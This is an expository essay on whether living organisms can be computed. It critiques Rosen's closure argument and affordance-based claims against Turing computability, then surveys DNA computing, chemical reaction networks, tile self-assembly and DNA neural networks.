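- Metabolism, f, turns nutrients A into products B, so B = f(A).
- Repair, Φ, makes new f out of the products, so f = Φ(B).
- Replication, β, makes new Φ out of f, so Φ = β(f). (This has nothing to do with copying DNA.)

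The last equation leaves open what makes β. Rosen's answer was that the products already act as β, so β = B. Then f makes B, Φ makes f, B makes Φ, and only the nutrients come from outside.

Rosen described this in Aristotle's vocabulary. The material cause of a marble statue is the marble, and its efficient cause is the sculptor. Organisms take in matter, but they make all their own efficient causes, so he called them closed to efficient causation. In the wording of *A Matter of Time* (2026), other processes in the same system produce and maintain every component that acts as an efficient cause. A car is not closed in this way, because a factory makes its pistons.

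To show how a product can act as a map, Rosen fixed one product, b, and considered what each possible repair map makes from it. If different repair maps always make different enzymes from b, one can work backwards from the enzyme to the repair map that made it. This backward rule is β. But if a cell has two possible enzymes and two products, there are four possible repair maps, because each product can be assigned either enzyme. Only two results are possible for b, so the enzyme does not identify the map. The method works only if something rules out enough of the possible maps. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) concludes that the replication map does not follow from the rest of the set-up, as Rosen had suggested, and has to be postulated. This matters little for the biology, because cells plainly do replace their enzymes, but it makes closure an assumption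 of the theory.

Rosen never worked through a chemical example. *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* gives one, with three kinds of raw material, S, T and U, and two catalysts, STU and SU. STU helps S and T join into ST, and SU helps ST and U join into new STU. STU also helps S and U join into new SU. Both catalysts break down over time, and each helps to make the other.

### From the loop to a limit on machines

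*Closing the Loop* (2024) points out that Rosen, in *Life Itself*, called a model "simulable" if a Turing machine could evaluate it. He called a system a mechanism if all its models are simulable. He argued that every mechanism has a largest model, which contains everything in its other models and is built by adding together descriptions of the system's smallest parts.

The loop seems to prevent this. A description of f refers to Φ, a description of Φ refers to β, and a description of β refers back to f. No part has a complete description of its own, so there are no separate descriptions to add up. In a program, what acts is also separate from what it acts on, since a Turing machine's rules change the tape but nothing on the tape makes the rules. In an organism, everything that makes something is itself made. Rosen concluded that a system with such a loop has no largest model, is not a mechanism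 and is not simulable.

It is true that a computer running a model of the STU network does not make its own chips, but the separation of program and data is much weaker than the argument requires. Turing's universal machine keeps the description of another machine on its tape and can rewrite that description. Self-reference is also an ordinary part of computing. In 1938 Kleene proved that in any programming system as powerful as Turing's, one can write programs that obtain and use their own full description.

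Rosen also rejected von Neumann's self-copying automaton as a model of life. According to *Genealogies of organizational closure*, he thought it logically inconsistent because it confuses a universal computer, which handles symbols, with a universal constructor, which builds things. But a version of the design has run on an ordinary computer since 1994, with the parent building every part of its offspring, and it could not run if the design were inconsistent. Rosen's objection makes more sense as a complaint that simulated grid cells are not matter.

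### Computable models of the same loop

In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed the loop in the lambda calculus, a system Church devised in the 1930s that can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Everything in it is a function, and any function can take any function, including itself, as input. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* reports that they found an expression that solves all three of Rosen's equations.

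A solution takes only a few lines. Write f A for the result of giving A to f. With β = B, the equations are B = f A, f = Φ B and Φ = B f. Putting the last into the middle one gives f = (B f) B, and replacing B by f A gives

f = ((f A) f) (f A).

So f has to equal an expression that contains f. Let G turn any x into ((x A) x)(x A), so that the condition becomes f = G(f). Let W turn any x into G(x x). Then W W = G(W W) by definition, so f = W W is a solution. B and Φ follow from it. Programmers use the same trick to define functions that call themselves.

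Algorithms can therefore solve the equations, but the equations describe little about life, since a function that returns itself for every input also solves them, with f, Φ and B all equal to that function.

The chemical version is a better test, because it has the loop and something happens in it. Its inventors found by calculation that it can keep itself going while both catalysts decay, that it can recover after losing one of them completely, and that it dies out if it starts with too little. A toy version with invented numbers shows why the circle does not trouble a computer. At each step, half of each catalyst breaks down, and each catalyst makes as many units of the other as there are of itself, up to a limit of 4. The system is steady with 8 units of each. Suppose an accident then destroys all the SU:

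| Step | STU | SU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The amounts climb back towards 8. The amount of each catalyst depends on the amount of the other one step earlier, so the computer never has to solve for both at once. In cells, too, the ribosomes present in one hour build the proteins for the next hour's ribosomes.

If both amounts start at zero, they stay there, because no maker can work until the others are present. The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who has extended Rosen's theory, calls this the starting problem (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024, *Naturalizing relevance realization*). This problem is a real puzzle about the origin of life, but a simulation can start with some of each catalyst, as a daughter cell does.

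Other critics disputed the proof itself. *Integral Biomathics* reports the objection that Rosen's central conclusion is wrong because the machines he ruled out are not the ones that artificial life researchers would use. By 2010, when María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues reviewed the mathematics, the dispute extended to whether the whole argument was valid. They found it uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts, but controversial that, as a corollary, nobody can simulate one.

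Rosen's defenders can fairly say that the models are too small. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* describes one that treats A, B, f and Φ as single entities, whereas Rosen meant whole sets of nutrients and enzymes. But replacing one enzyme with thousands makes the program longer without making the system uncomputable.

### The defenders' answers

*Closing the Loop* argues that many critics have misread Rosen, and that his real point was that sequential models of computation cannot capture self-reference. It compares the loop to communicating X-machines, in which several machines, each with its own states and memory, run side by side and exchange messages. This may well be a more natural picture of a cell. The model is organised differently from a Turing machine but cannot compute more, because a Turing machine can simulate any number of ordinary machines by advancing each in turn.

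Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) offer a more careful defence in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They accept that Mossio and his co-authors modelled the loop on a computer. They read "no largest model" as a claim like Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Likewise, they argue, any formal model of an organism will leave out some of its behaviour, even after the model is extended to include what it missed before.

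Even if this is true, it does not distinguish organisms from computers. For any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, there is some input on which Turing's universal machine runs for ever but the theory cannot prove that it does. If the theory could prove every such fact, a program could search its proofs to settle which machines run for ever, which Turing showed to be impossible. So no such theory captures everything a universal machine does, even though the machine is computable by definition.

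Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, treat Rosen's conclusion as settled, calling the irreducibility of living organisation "a proven mathematical result". They rely on Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie, who rebuilt the proofs with more careful mathematics. In Louie's version, a system is closed only if it makes all its efficient causes, so there are no degrees of closure. Bishop and Nasuto infer that adding parts to a mechanism can never turn it into an organism.

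But a property can be all or nothing and still be easy to compute. A string of brackets either balances or does not, and a Turing machine with three working states can tell which. Given a finite list of reactions with their catalysts, a program can check for closure by looking for each catalyst among the products. In the STU network, closure breaks if an engineer supplies SU and returns if STU makes SU again, so changing one reaction is enough to break or restore it.

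The argument also depends on what "mechanism" means. Bishop and Nasuto use the word for a system whose organisation comes from outside, such as a clock. An organism is not a mechanism in that sense, but whether a Turing machine can simulate a system doesn't depend on where its organisation came from. They also cite biochemical equations that Cornish-Bowden and colleagues wrote for the loop in 2007 as evidence that Rosen's scheme describes real metabolism, but a computer could use such equations to simulate the loop.

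### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's own argument does not need Rosen's mathematics. It concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what a thing offers an animal, good or bad. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can drive a screw, open a paint tin, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. It can also short-circuit a wire, which nobody could have done in 1265. An engine block can power a car, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down paper or crack coconuts on its corners. These uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another.

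Roli and colleagues argue that a program starts from a stock of objects, properties and actions that somebody has given it, and that whatever it produces follows from that stock. It can work out that an engine block will crack a coconut only if the stock includes or implies the facts that the block has hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They argue that organisms are not restricted in this way. Evolution is thought to have turned the lungs of some fish into swim bladders, and enzymes into the proteins of the eye's lens. Crows find new ways to use sticks. Roli and colleagues conclude that "not all organismic behaviors are Turing-computable".

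They argue that giving the program a body doesn't help. A robot whose task is to open a coconut might bump into the engine block and record that it is hard and sharp. But the robot has no way to determine that these properties matter and that it doesn't matter that the block moved left. If the solution takes several steps, the robot also has no measure of its progress, so it can only succeed by luck.

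The statement that nobody can list the uses in advance could mean three things.

It could mean that the list is infinite, and Jaeger and colleagues think it may be. But an infinite list can still be computable. For example, there are infinitely many balanced strings of brackets, and a short program can print them in order of length, so that each one eventually appears.

It could mean that the list has no rule, so that no program can print all the uses and nothing else. Some lists are like this, including the list of Turing machines that print for ever. A proof that the list of uses is also like this, together with evidence that organisms can still identify every use, would establish a difference of scope. But Turing's proof needed an exact definition of what was on the list, and Kauffman and his co-authors insist that uses have no such definition. Showing that one use can't be deduced from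 another is not enough either, because a program that prints every string of English words will eventually print "crack a coconut on the corner" without deducing it, and a robot can then try it.

Such a search is hopeless in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 strings of 20 words. Kauffman and Roli similarly point out that there are about 10^260 possible chains of 200 amino acids. They calculate that if every particle in the universe made a new chain at every shortest possible instant, making them all would take 10^37 times the age of the universe, though their own figures give 10^120. But a short program can specify all those chains. The size of a search affects efficiency, and organisms can't search everything either. They find good uses because evolution and learning have given them shortcuts, and programs can have shortcuts too.

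The remaining meaning, which the argument mostly relies on, is that nobody can formalise the list. "Use" has no exact boundary, and what counts as a use changes with the animal, its goals and the technology around it. Kauffman and Roli even say that set theory, and with it numbers and equations, cannot apply to new uses. One of their reasons is that we cannot prove whether the uses of a screwdriver and those of an engine block are the same, which they say we should be able to do with sets. This is a mistake, because two sets can be equal without our being able to prove it. The whole-number counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem formed a set even before the 1990s, when nobody could prove that it was empty.

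The point about vagueness is sounder, but it defeats the claim about scope, because computability is a property of exactly defined functions. If finding uses is not such a function, nobody can say that organisms compute it and Turing machines do not. Jaeger and colleagues accept this, writing that "it no longer makes sense to ask if organisms are computable" if nobody can formalise them completely. They present this as a stronger claim than Rosen's, but it is a different claim, about explanation. Programs can also handle vague concepts, since "chair" has no exact definition and trained networks recognise chairs.

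### Could physics do without the list?

A program that simulated the atoms of a crow, a stick and a tree would not need a list of uses. If the simulation were good enough, the crow in it would poke the stick into a hole whether or not any programmer had thought of that. Whether a Turing machine can simulate physics that well is an open question, but the answer depends on physics, not on whether the uses of an object can be listed.

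Kauffman and Roli consider this objection and reply that in biology the whole explains the parts. Hearts exist because animals that had them survived, they argue, so a theory of particles alone would miss the reason. This is a good point about explanation, but selection also happens through particles. A simulated animal with a bad heart would die without offspring even if the program contained no concept of a heart. The reply succeeds only if atoms in organisms move differently from how physics predicts, and Jaeger and colleagues say that their own account breaks no physical laws. Kauffman and Roli also discuss Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows every position and force, and answer that they mean "human impossibility", since people cannot foresee the future uses of screwdrivers. That is surely true, but every process involved could still be computable.

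The word "implicitly" causes similar trouble. Roli and colleagues discuss Avida, a computer simulation of self-copying programs that evolve. Some of the programs became parasites of others, and such results can surprise an observer. Roli and colleagues do not count this as real novelty, because the possibility was implicit in the rules of the simulation. By the same standard, every use of a stick is implicit in the physics of sticks, so either both cases count as new or neither does.

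They also argue that a learning program gets its goal from its designers, who choose what it must maximise, while an organism has its own goals because it must keep itself alive. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, criticised a related claim that AI lacks actions arising from the "historicity of internal organization". One commenter replied that this sounded like an obscure name for memory, which trained networks have in their billions of weights. This reply answers the point about history but does not address the argument about goals.

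Bacteria are a harder case for the theory. Jaeger and colleagues hold that every organism, even a bacterium, can tell what matters to it. They also describe a bacterium's steering towards food as an automatism that evolved by trial and error. In *E. coli*, a circuit no more powerful than a finite automaton controls this steering. Either such steering is enough for telling what matters, in which case a small program can do it, or the ability isn't common to all life.

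Outside this exchange, opinion is divided. The editorial to *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy* (2023) contrasts the 2022 paper, which is part of that collection, with Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin's optimism about what future machines can imitate. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies to a related book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith that they show at most a practical impossibility with present mathematical techniques, not a logical one. The same reply fits the argument from uses. Programs have also become much better at improvising since 2022. Language models now write and test software for problems that nobody had spelled out in advance, though people still choose most of their goals.

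### Biological hypercomputation

Hypercomputation means computing functions that no Turing machine can compute. In *Biological Hypercomputation*, Maldonado and Gómez-Cruz (2012) claim that living things perform a "non-classical" kind of hypercomputation, which widens the meaning of "computing" to include interaction with an environment, parallel processing and physical embodiment. They distinguish this from the "classical" kind, which would solve problems such as determining whether a given machine ever halts.

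The main arguments that organisms cannot be computed are that organisms are more than machines, that no shorter description can replace watching life unfold, that organisms and their surroundings shape each other, and that cells do not separate hardware from software. Most of these are real differences in organisation, but none of the arguments includes an example of a function that an organism computes and a Turing machine cannot. Maldonado and Gómez-Cruz state that "living systems lack an algorithmic solution" but do not specify the problem to be solved. The super-Turing analog networks do have a specific uncomputable function, although someone has to put it into their weights.

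Part of Maldonado and Gómez-Cruz's argument rests on the mistaken claim that the Turing machine is a device for solving problems in P, the class of problems that a machine can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. Turing machines can solve far more, including problems that take exponential time. Their examples of life's highly complex problems, which include protein folding and self-repair, therefore show at most a difference in efficiency.

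Interaction is the best candidate for something organisms do that a Turing machine cannot. A textbook Turing machine works on a fixed input, while an organism keeps receiving new input, possibly from an environment that no program could predict. But so does a laptop connected to a Geiger counter. Its output may be uncomputable too, and the uncomputability would come from the radioactive source. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015) make the general point in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* that the mechanisms of a mind may be very different from a Turing machine's while its computing power is the same.

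### Simulating a process and having it

Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet, to show that reproducing the form of a process is not the same as producing the process.

The distinction between simulating an organism and being one is sound, but it cannot support Rosen's claim that no Turing machine can simulate an organism, because it assumes that the simulation might succeed. The 2022 claim that algorithms cannot find new uses does not rely on it either, since that claim is about behaviour, such as whether a robot can open a coconut. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, does rely on it when he argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while algorithms only imitate this. Bishop and Nasuto rely on it most, because their conclusion is about metabolism and consciousness,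 and they could accept a perfect simulation of every cell without giving it up.

They propose that a system has a process only if it is physically identical to that process, and that "anything short of identity remains, at some level of description, simulation". This test works for storms and metabolism. The numbers in the STU table replace each other on paper, but no molecule is made, and the computer that produced them still depends on a factory for spare parts. The test works badly for arithmetic, because an abacus and a pocket calculator both really add despite having almost nothing physical in common.

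Learning falls between adding, which a computer can really do, and raining, which it can only simulate. Bishop and Nasuto cite work on *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism that contracts when something taps it. After repeated taps it becomes less likely to contract, because chemical reactions inside the cell modify its touch receptors. They say that this chemistry is the learning, and that no program is involved. But if a robot used a counter to flinch less often after each tap, its response would really weaken too. In that respect learning is closer to adding. The robot would not be alive, and it would not repair its own counter, which is the difference Rosen's loop describes.

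## Computers built from DNA and chemical reactions, from 1994

Rosen, Kauffman and their allies looked for something that living things do and programs cannot. Engineers have meanwhile made molecules carry out computations chosen in advance. Their results bear on two of the four claimed differences, efficiency and scope. DNA at first seemed more efficient because a drop of fluid holds trillions of molecules that can all react at once. The scope of what ordinary chemical reactions can compute depends on whether errors are allowed.

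### Adleman's seven points

Adleman (1994), in *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems*, used DNA to determine whether a map had a certain kind of route. The map had seven points, numbered 0 to 6, and 14 one-way roads between them. The route had to lead from 0 to 6 and visit every other point exactly once, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian path. This map has only one such route, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and it is easy to find by looking. The problem is much harder on large maps, where every method known in 1994 could take time that grew exponentially with the number of points.

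Adleman, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, proceeded like this:

- He chose a random string of 20 letters for each point. For each road he made a strand that starts with the last ten letters of the point it leaves and ends with the first ten letters of the point it enters. (Roads out of 0 and into 6 carry all 20 letters of those points.)
- For each point from 1 to 5 he made a splint with the complementary letters. The splint for point 3 pairs with the end of the road from 2 to 3 and with the start of the road from 3 to 4, and holds them together while an enzyme joins them. He mixed about 3 × 10^13 copies of each road with the splints. After four hours the tube held strands for random routes of many lengths.
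- He ran the polymerase chain reaction, which multiplies only DNA with two chosen sequences at its ends. Strands that began with 0 and ended with 6 soon outnumbered the rest.
- He sorted the strands by length, using an electric field that pulls short DNA through a gel faster than long DNA. He kept those of 140 letters, the length of a route through seven points.
- He separated the double strands, added magnetic beads that carried the complement of point 1, and kept only what stuck to them. He repeated this for points 2, 3, 4 and 5.
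- He multiplied whatever remained and ran it on a gel. Any DNA there meant that the answer was yes.

The procedure removes wrong routes at different stages. The route 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 skips a point, so its strand has only 120 letters and falls outside the right band on the gel. The route 0, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has the right length but lacks point 1, so its strand washes off the first beads. The procedure took about seven days in the laboratory, including one for the beads.

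The scale of the computation excited people. Adleman counted each joining of two strands as one operation, which gave about 10^14 operations in a tiny tube, and he thought 10^20 was feasible. At that scale, the tube would have been more than a thousand times faster than the supercomputers of 1994, which did 10^12 operations a second. One joule could power about 2 × 10^19 joins, against at most 10^9 operations in a supercomputer. DNA has since lost its lead in speed, because the largest machines now do more than 10^18 operations a second. It still leads in energy efficiency by about eight powers of ten, but this compares joining two strands with doing arithmetic, and Adleman himself thought that multiplying two 100-digit numbers with DNA would be a daunting task.

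The method does not scale to large problems. If each point has two roads out, every added point doubles the number of routes, and the tube must hold roughly one strand for each route. For 80 points, that is about 6 × 10^23 strands of 1,600 letters each, or half a tonne of DNA. For 100 points, it is about 700,000 tonnes.

Mac Dónaill (1996), in *On the Scalability of Molecular Computational Solutions to NP Problems*, put this into a formula. If making a system 10^k times larger raises the number of points it can handle from n1 to n2, then 10^k × 2^n1 = 2^n2, so the gain n2 − n1 is k divided by log10 2, or about 3.3k. Going from a picomole of DNA to a whole mole, a factor of 10^12, adds 40 points. Going from a single molecule to every particle in the universe, about 10^80, adds 266. The molecules save time by working in parallel, but the amount of matter needed grows exponentially instead.

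Ordinary programs can solve larger problems because they don't try every route. They drop a partial route as soon as it repeats a point, whereas Adleman's DNA went on building it. In 2006 a program proved which tour of 85,900 points was the shortest without listing the tours. DNA search saves time and energy on each step, but not enough to make up for trying every route.

Adleman ended his paper by suggesting a different design, a general-purpose computer made of one large molecule and a ribosome-like set of enzymes that rewrite it. Nobody has built this computer, which is close to Bennett's enzymatic machine.

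### Counting with molecules

A Turing machine needs symbols in a definite order, and the molecules in a well-stirred fluid have no order. Researchers therefore assumed that chemistry could compute in only two ways. It could store information in the arrangement of parts, as on a strand of DNA, or it could represent each yes-or-no signal by a high or low concentration of its own kind of molecule. The second method gives only logic circuits, the lowest level of scope, because a larger problem needs new kinds of molecule.

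In 2008 Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues showed that this was wrong in *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks*. A chemical reaction network is a finite list of reactions among kinds of molecules. By storing information as the exact number of molecules of each kind, it can imitate a counter machine, which has a finite table of rules and a few counters that each hold a whole number. One of the machine's two instructions adds 1 to a counter. The other subtracts 1, unless the counter is at zero, in which case the machine jumps to a different state.

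Counters are enough for universal computation because a whole number can serve as a stack, as a fraction did in Siegelmann and Sontag's network, and two stacks can replace a tape. Doubling a binary number puts a 0 on top of the stack, doubling it and adding one puts a 1 on top, and halving it removes the top symbol, which becomes the remainder. The following network doubles the number of A molecules and gives the result as B molecules. Exactly one molecule of S, P, Q or H is present at any time, and its type indicates the machine's state.

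| Reaction | What it does |
|---|---|
| S + A → P | subtracts one A |
| S → H | halts, if no A is left |
| P → Q + B | adds one B |
| Q → S + B | adds another B and goes back to the start |

Starting with one S and three A's, the network should go round three times, use up the A's, and halt with one H and six B's.

The trouble is the second reaction. It is meant to happen only when the A's have run out, but no reaction starts because a molecule is missing. S can turn into H by itself at any moment. In effect there is a race between S meeting an A and S changing on its own. The two reactions have rate constants k1 and k2, and the fluid has volume v. If one A is left, S meets it and reacts at the rate k1/v, since molecules meet less often in a larger volume. S changes on its own at the rate k2. The chance that the wrong reaction comes first is its share of the total:

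error = k2/(k1/v + k2)

With k1/v = 1 and k2 = 0.01, the probability of error when one A is left is 0.01/1.01, just under 1 percent. The correct reaction is faster when more A's are left, so the probability falls to 0.5 percent with two and 0.33 percent with three. Doubling three therefore fails about 1.8 percent of the time. If the error occurs when one A is left, the network halts with four B's instead of six.

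If a program makes 100 such subtractions, each at the worst case of a single molecule, the chance that all of them succeed is (1/1.01)^100, or 37 percent, so the program fails 63 percent of the time. Making k2 a hundred times smaller cuts the failure rate to about 1 percent, but a program with 10,000 subtractions then fails 63 percent of the time. A fixed error per step therefore can't keep the chance of failure low in a computation whose length isn't known beforehand. The smaller k2 also makes every legitimate jump a hundred times slower.

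Soloveichik and colleagues solved this by making the wrong reaction slower at every step. *Computing with Chemical Reaction Networks* (Brijder, 2018) gives a version in which a single clock molecule has several forms, for example three, called T1, T2 and T3. The machine can jump only when it meets the clock in form T1, so S → H becomes S + T1 → H + T3. The clock drifts down from T3 to T2 to T1, and another molecule, D, pushes it back up: T1 + D → T2 + D, and T2 + D → T3 + D. If there are many D's, the clock is in form T1 only about 1/D² of the time, because each of the two upward reactions is about D times faster than the drift down. Each successful subtraction, S + A → P + D, releases one more D, which makes the jump slower still.

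If there are 100 D's at the start, the chances of error at successive subtractions are at most 1/100², 1/101², 1/102² and so on, ignoring a constant factor that depends on the reaction rates. These add up to about 0.01, so the total risk never exceeds about 1 percent, however many subtractions there are. Starting with 1,000 D's reduces it to 0.1 percent. A clock with only two forms would not be accurate enough, because its chances of error would be 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on, which add up to 1 after about 170 subtractions.

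So a fixed list of reactions can carry out any computation, and the chance of error can be made as small as anyone likes by choosing the starting amount of D. Soloveichik and colleagues also found a faster design that simulates a Turing machine directly, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the machine's running time.

This does not contradict the theorem of Maass and Orponen that a noisy analog system can do no more than a finite automaton. Their theorem applies to quantities that stay within bounds, while molecule counts can grow without limit if the container grows too. A container of fixed size holds only so many molecules, so the network inside it has a finite number of states.

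### Why mistakes widen the scope

The remaining chance of error can be tiny but not zero. For any chemical reaction network, an algorithm can determine whether a given kind of molecule could ever appear from a given starting mixture. Richard Karp and Raymond Miller proved this in the 1960s for an equivalent model. If a network followed a Turing machine without any possibility of error, an H molecule could appear if and only if the machine halts. The algorithm could then be used to determine which machines halt, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

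The algorithm exists because extra molecules never prevent a reaction. Whatever can happen among three molecules can also happen among five, with two left unused. But no algorithm can determine in general whether the H molecule will *probably* appear.

Networks without error can still do useful things. To tell whether the number of X molecules is odd or even, start with a single Y and use two reactions, X + Y → N and X + N → Y. Each X flips the marker and disappears. Three X's turn Y into N, then Y, then N, so the answer is odd. To find the larger of two numbers, Chen, Doty and Soloveichik (2012), in *Deterministic Function Computation with Chemical Reaction Networks*, use four reactions:

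- X1 → Z1 + Y
- X2 → Z2 + Y
- Z1 + Z2 → K
- K + Y → nothing

With three X1's and five X2's, the first two reactions make eight Y's. The third makes three K's, which remove three Y's and leave five. The order and speeds of the reactions don't affect the result.

In 2006 Dana Angluin, James Aspnes and David Eisenstat proved that such error-free networks can answer exactly the semilinear yes-or-no questions, and Chen, Doty and Soloveichik extended the result to functions. Roughly, a function is semilinear if its graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. The function that gives the larger of two numbers has two pieces, one for each case. Multiplication is not semilinear, because 1 × x, 2 × x, 3 × x and so on are infinitely many lines, each steeper than the last. Squares and powers of two are not semilinear either. The networks can add, compare and find remainders, but little else.

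Everything so far leaves open when an answer counts as final. Cummings, Doty and Soloveichik, in *Probability 1 computation with chemical reaction networks*, sorted the possibilities for yes-or-no questions about molecule counts:

| The answer counts when | No error allowed | Small chance of error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| the first "yes" or "no" molecule appears | only questions with the same answer for every input | whatever a Turing machine can decide |
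| no possible reaction could change it any more | semilinear questions | whatever a Turing machine can decide |
| it has in fact stopped changing | more than a Turing machine can decide | more than a Turing machine can decide |

The top left entry is so weak because a network of that kind cannot change its answer once it has given one. Suppose the right answer is yes for three molecules and no for five. In a tube with five, three of them can react first and produce a "yes" before the other two react. Only a network that can still change its answer can then correct the mistake.

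The network in the bottom row is not a chemical super-computer, because an observer can't tell when its answer is final. To work out whether a Turing machine ever halts, for example, the network shows "no" at the start, simulates the machine, and switches to "yes" if the simulation halts. Because the simulation can make errors, the network repeats it forever, with more steps and a smaller chance of error each time. With probability 1 it makes only finitely many mistakes, so its answer is eventually right and stays right. But someone who sees "no" after a year can't tell whether it will change to "yes" next week.

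A laptop can do the same by printing "no" and crossing it out later if necessary. Under this rule, an ordinary Turing machine decides exactly the same class of questions as the chemical network. The class is larger than usual because the rule is looser, not because the network is chemical.

Reactions among loose molecules can compute whatever a Turing machine can if some chance of error is allowed, but much less if it is not. They also need a great many molecules for memory. Storing any string of n bits as a molecule count takes up to 2^n molecules, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and a trillion for 40. A hundred bits take 1.3 × 10^30, which would weigh 38 tonnes even if the molecules were as light as water molecules. Soloveichik and colleagues point out that no design can avoid this growth if the number of kinds of molecule is fixed while the memory can grow. By contrast, a strand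 of DNA can hold 100 bits in 50 letters.

### Strands that push each other off

The reactions described so far are theoretical, and engineers mostly use strand displacement to carry them out. According to *Nano scale instance-based learning using non-specific hybridization of DNA sequences*, many researchers, frustrated by the exponential amounts of DNA in Adleman's approach, turned to this method and to self-assembling tiles.

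Strand displacement starts with two paired strands, one of which is longer and has a short unpaired end called a toehold. *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks* (Cherry, 2024) uses toeholds of five or seven letters. A loose strand that matches the toehold and the region next to it binds to the toehold first, then competes letter by letter with the shorter strand until that strand falls off. The freed strand can then displace another. The process needs no enzyme, and designers can control which strands react with each other by choosing their letters.

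If a complex releases its output only after two different strands have each displaced part of it, it acts as an AND gate. The same mechanism can carry out a reaction such as A + B → C, with a different DNA sequence representing each kind of molecule. Brijder describes a general recipe for turning any reaction network into DNA, so the universal networks could be built from DNA, at least in principle. However, the translation is approximate. Because a reaction like X → 2X cannot create matter, the DNA version needs a supply of helper strands, which it gradually uses up. The reactions in a sealed tube therefore eventually stop, and a universal network would need someone to keep adding strands and enlarging the tube.

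Molecules in a stirred fluid have no fixed arrangement, but DNA tiles can join into an ordered sheet. In the 1990s Erik Winfree worked out how these tiles, small DNA structures with sticky edges, could compute as the sheet grows. At the right temperature, a tile stays attached only if at least two of its edges match. Suppose each new tile sits on two tiles in the row below, like a brick, and there is one kind of tile for each pair of bits that could be below it. The tile carries a 1 if exactly one of those bits is 1, and a 0 otherwise. From a single 1 in a row of 0s, the next rows come out as 1 1, then 1 0 1, then 1 1 1 1, then 1 0 0 0 1.

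With other tiles, each row can represent the tape of a Turing machine at one moment, and the row above it the tape one step later. Winfree proved that such a system is universal. The number of tiles it needs is about the number of tape squares multiplied by the number of steps, far fewer than 2^n loose molecules.

Experiments have achieved part of what the theory describes. In 2004 Paul Rothemund, Nick Papadakis and Winfree grew the pattern of 1s and 0s above, with between 1 and 10 percent of the tiles wrong. In 2019 Damien Woods, David Doty and colleagues designed 355 tiles and used subsets of them to run 21 programs on six bits, including sorting, recognising palindromes and counting to 63. Fewer than one tile in 3,000 was wrong. At that rate a sheet of 3,000 tiles still contains an error more often than not. Long computations would therefore need some way to reduce errors as they run,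 as the counter machines do.

### Neural networks in a tube

The largest strand displacement systems recognise patterns. The first DNA neural network appeared in 2011 and held four patterns of four bits each. It could recall them from incomplete versions, according to the Foresight Institute's *A four artificial neuron network from 112 DNA strands*.

In 2018 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian at the California Institute of Technology scaled this up with a simpler principle, which Cherry's thesis explains. One strand stands for each black pixel of the input image, and the network stores an image for each answer. Each input strand that matches a black pixel of a stored image produces a strand for that answer. Other molecules then bind pairs of strands for different answers, taking both out of the reaction, until strands for only one answer are left.

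On a grid of three by three pixels, the left column and bottom row form an L, and the top row and middle column form a T. Each letter has five black pixels, and they share two. A perfect L produces five units for L and two for T. The two T units cancel two of the L units, leaving three. An L with the middle pixel of the left column erased and the middle pixel of the top row blackened produces four units for L and three for T, so L still wins by one.

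The real network did this with digits on a grid of 100 pixels, 20 of them black. It could store the digits 1 to 9 and gave the right answer for test images with up to 30 of the 100 pixels flipped. Every pair of answers needs its own cancelling molecule, so nine answers take 36 and a hundred would take 4,950. The network also doesn't represent which pixels are next to each other, so it treats a digit shifted sideways as an entirely different pattern. A later group added a layer that compares patches of the image, and *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* reports that the resulting network could sort 144-bit patterns into 32 categories.

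In all these systems, an electronic computer had worked out the stored patterns. In *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* (September 2025), Cherry and Qian described a DNA network that learns in the test tube itself. The network's connections start out switched off. The experimenter adds a training image together with a DNA strand that represents the right answer, and the two switch on the connections between that image's pixels and that answer. After several examples, the concentrations of the active connections form an average of the images, which serves as the memory. The same set of molecules can learn different pairs of digits, depending on the examples it is given. Huang and Noh (2025), in *DNA Circuits That Learn*, stress that the whole process happens in a single tube without enzymes.

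Caltech's *DNA-based neural network learns from examples to solve problems* describes a seven-year project whose droplets contained more than a thousand types of DNA strand. *A profile in courage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Cherry and Qian spent the first three years on a design they had to abandon. It also gives the network's accuracy on handwritten digits as 53 to 81 percent. If those figures are for choices between two digits, as in Cherry's thesis, the lowest is barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The network also works only once, since nothing resets the strands. The chemistry is impressive, but any phone does the task better, so the network does not support the idea that molecules compute more efficiently than chips.

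Networks with feedback are the most ambitious designs so far. Dack, Qureshi and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks that approximate arbitrary dynamics*, whose work came out in the journal *Cell Systems* in 2026, build each neuron from a single kind of molecule, Y. It forms at a small constant rate g. It also multiplies at a rate s, the weighted sum of the input concentrations, or decays if s is negative. When two Y's meet, one disappears. The concentration settles where these balance:

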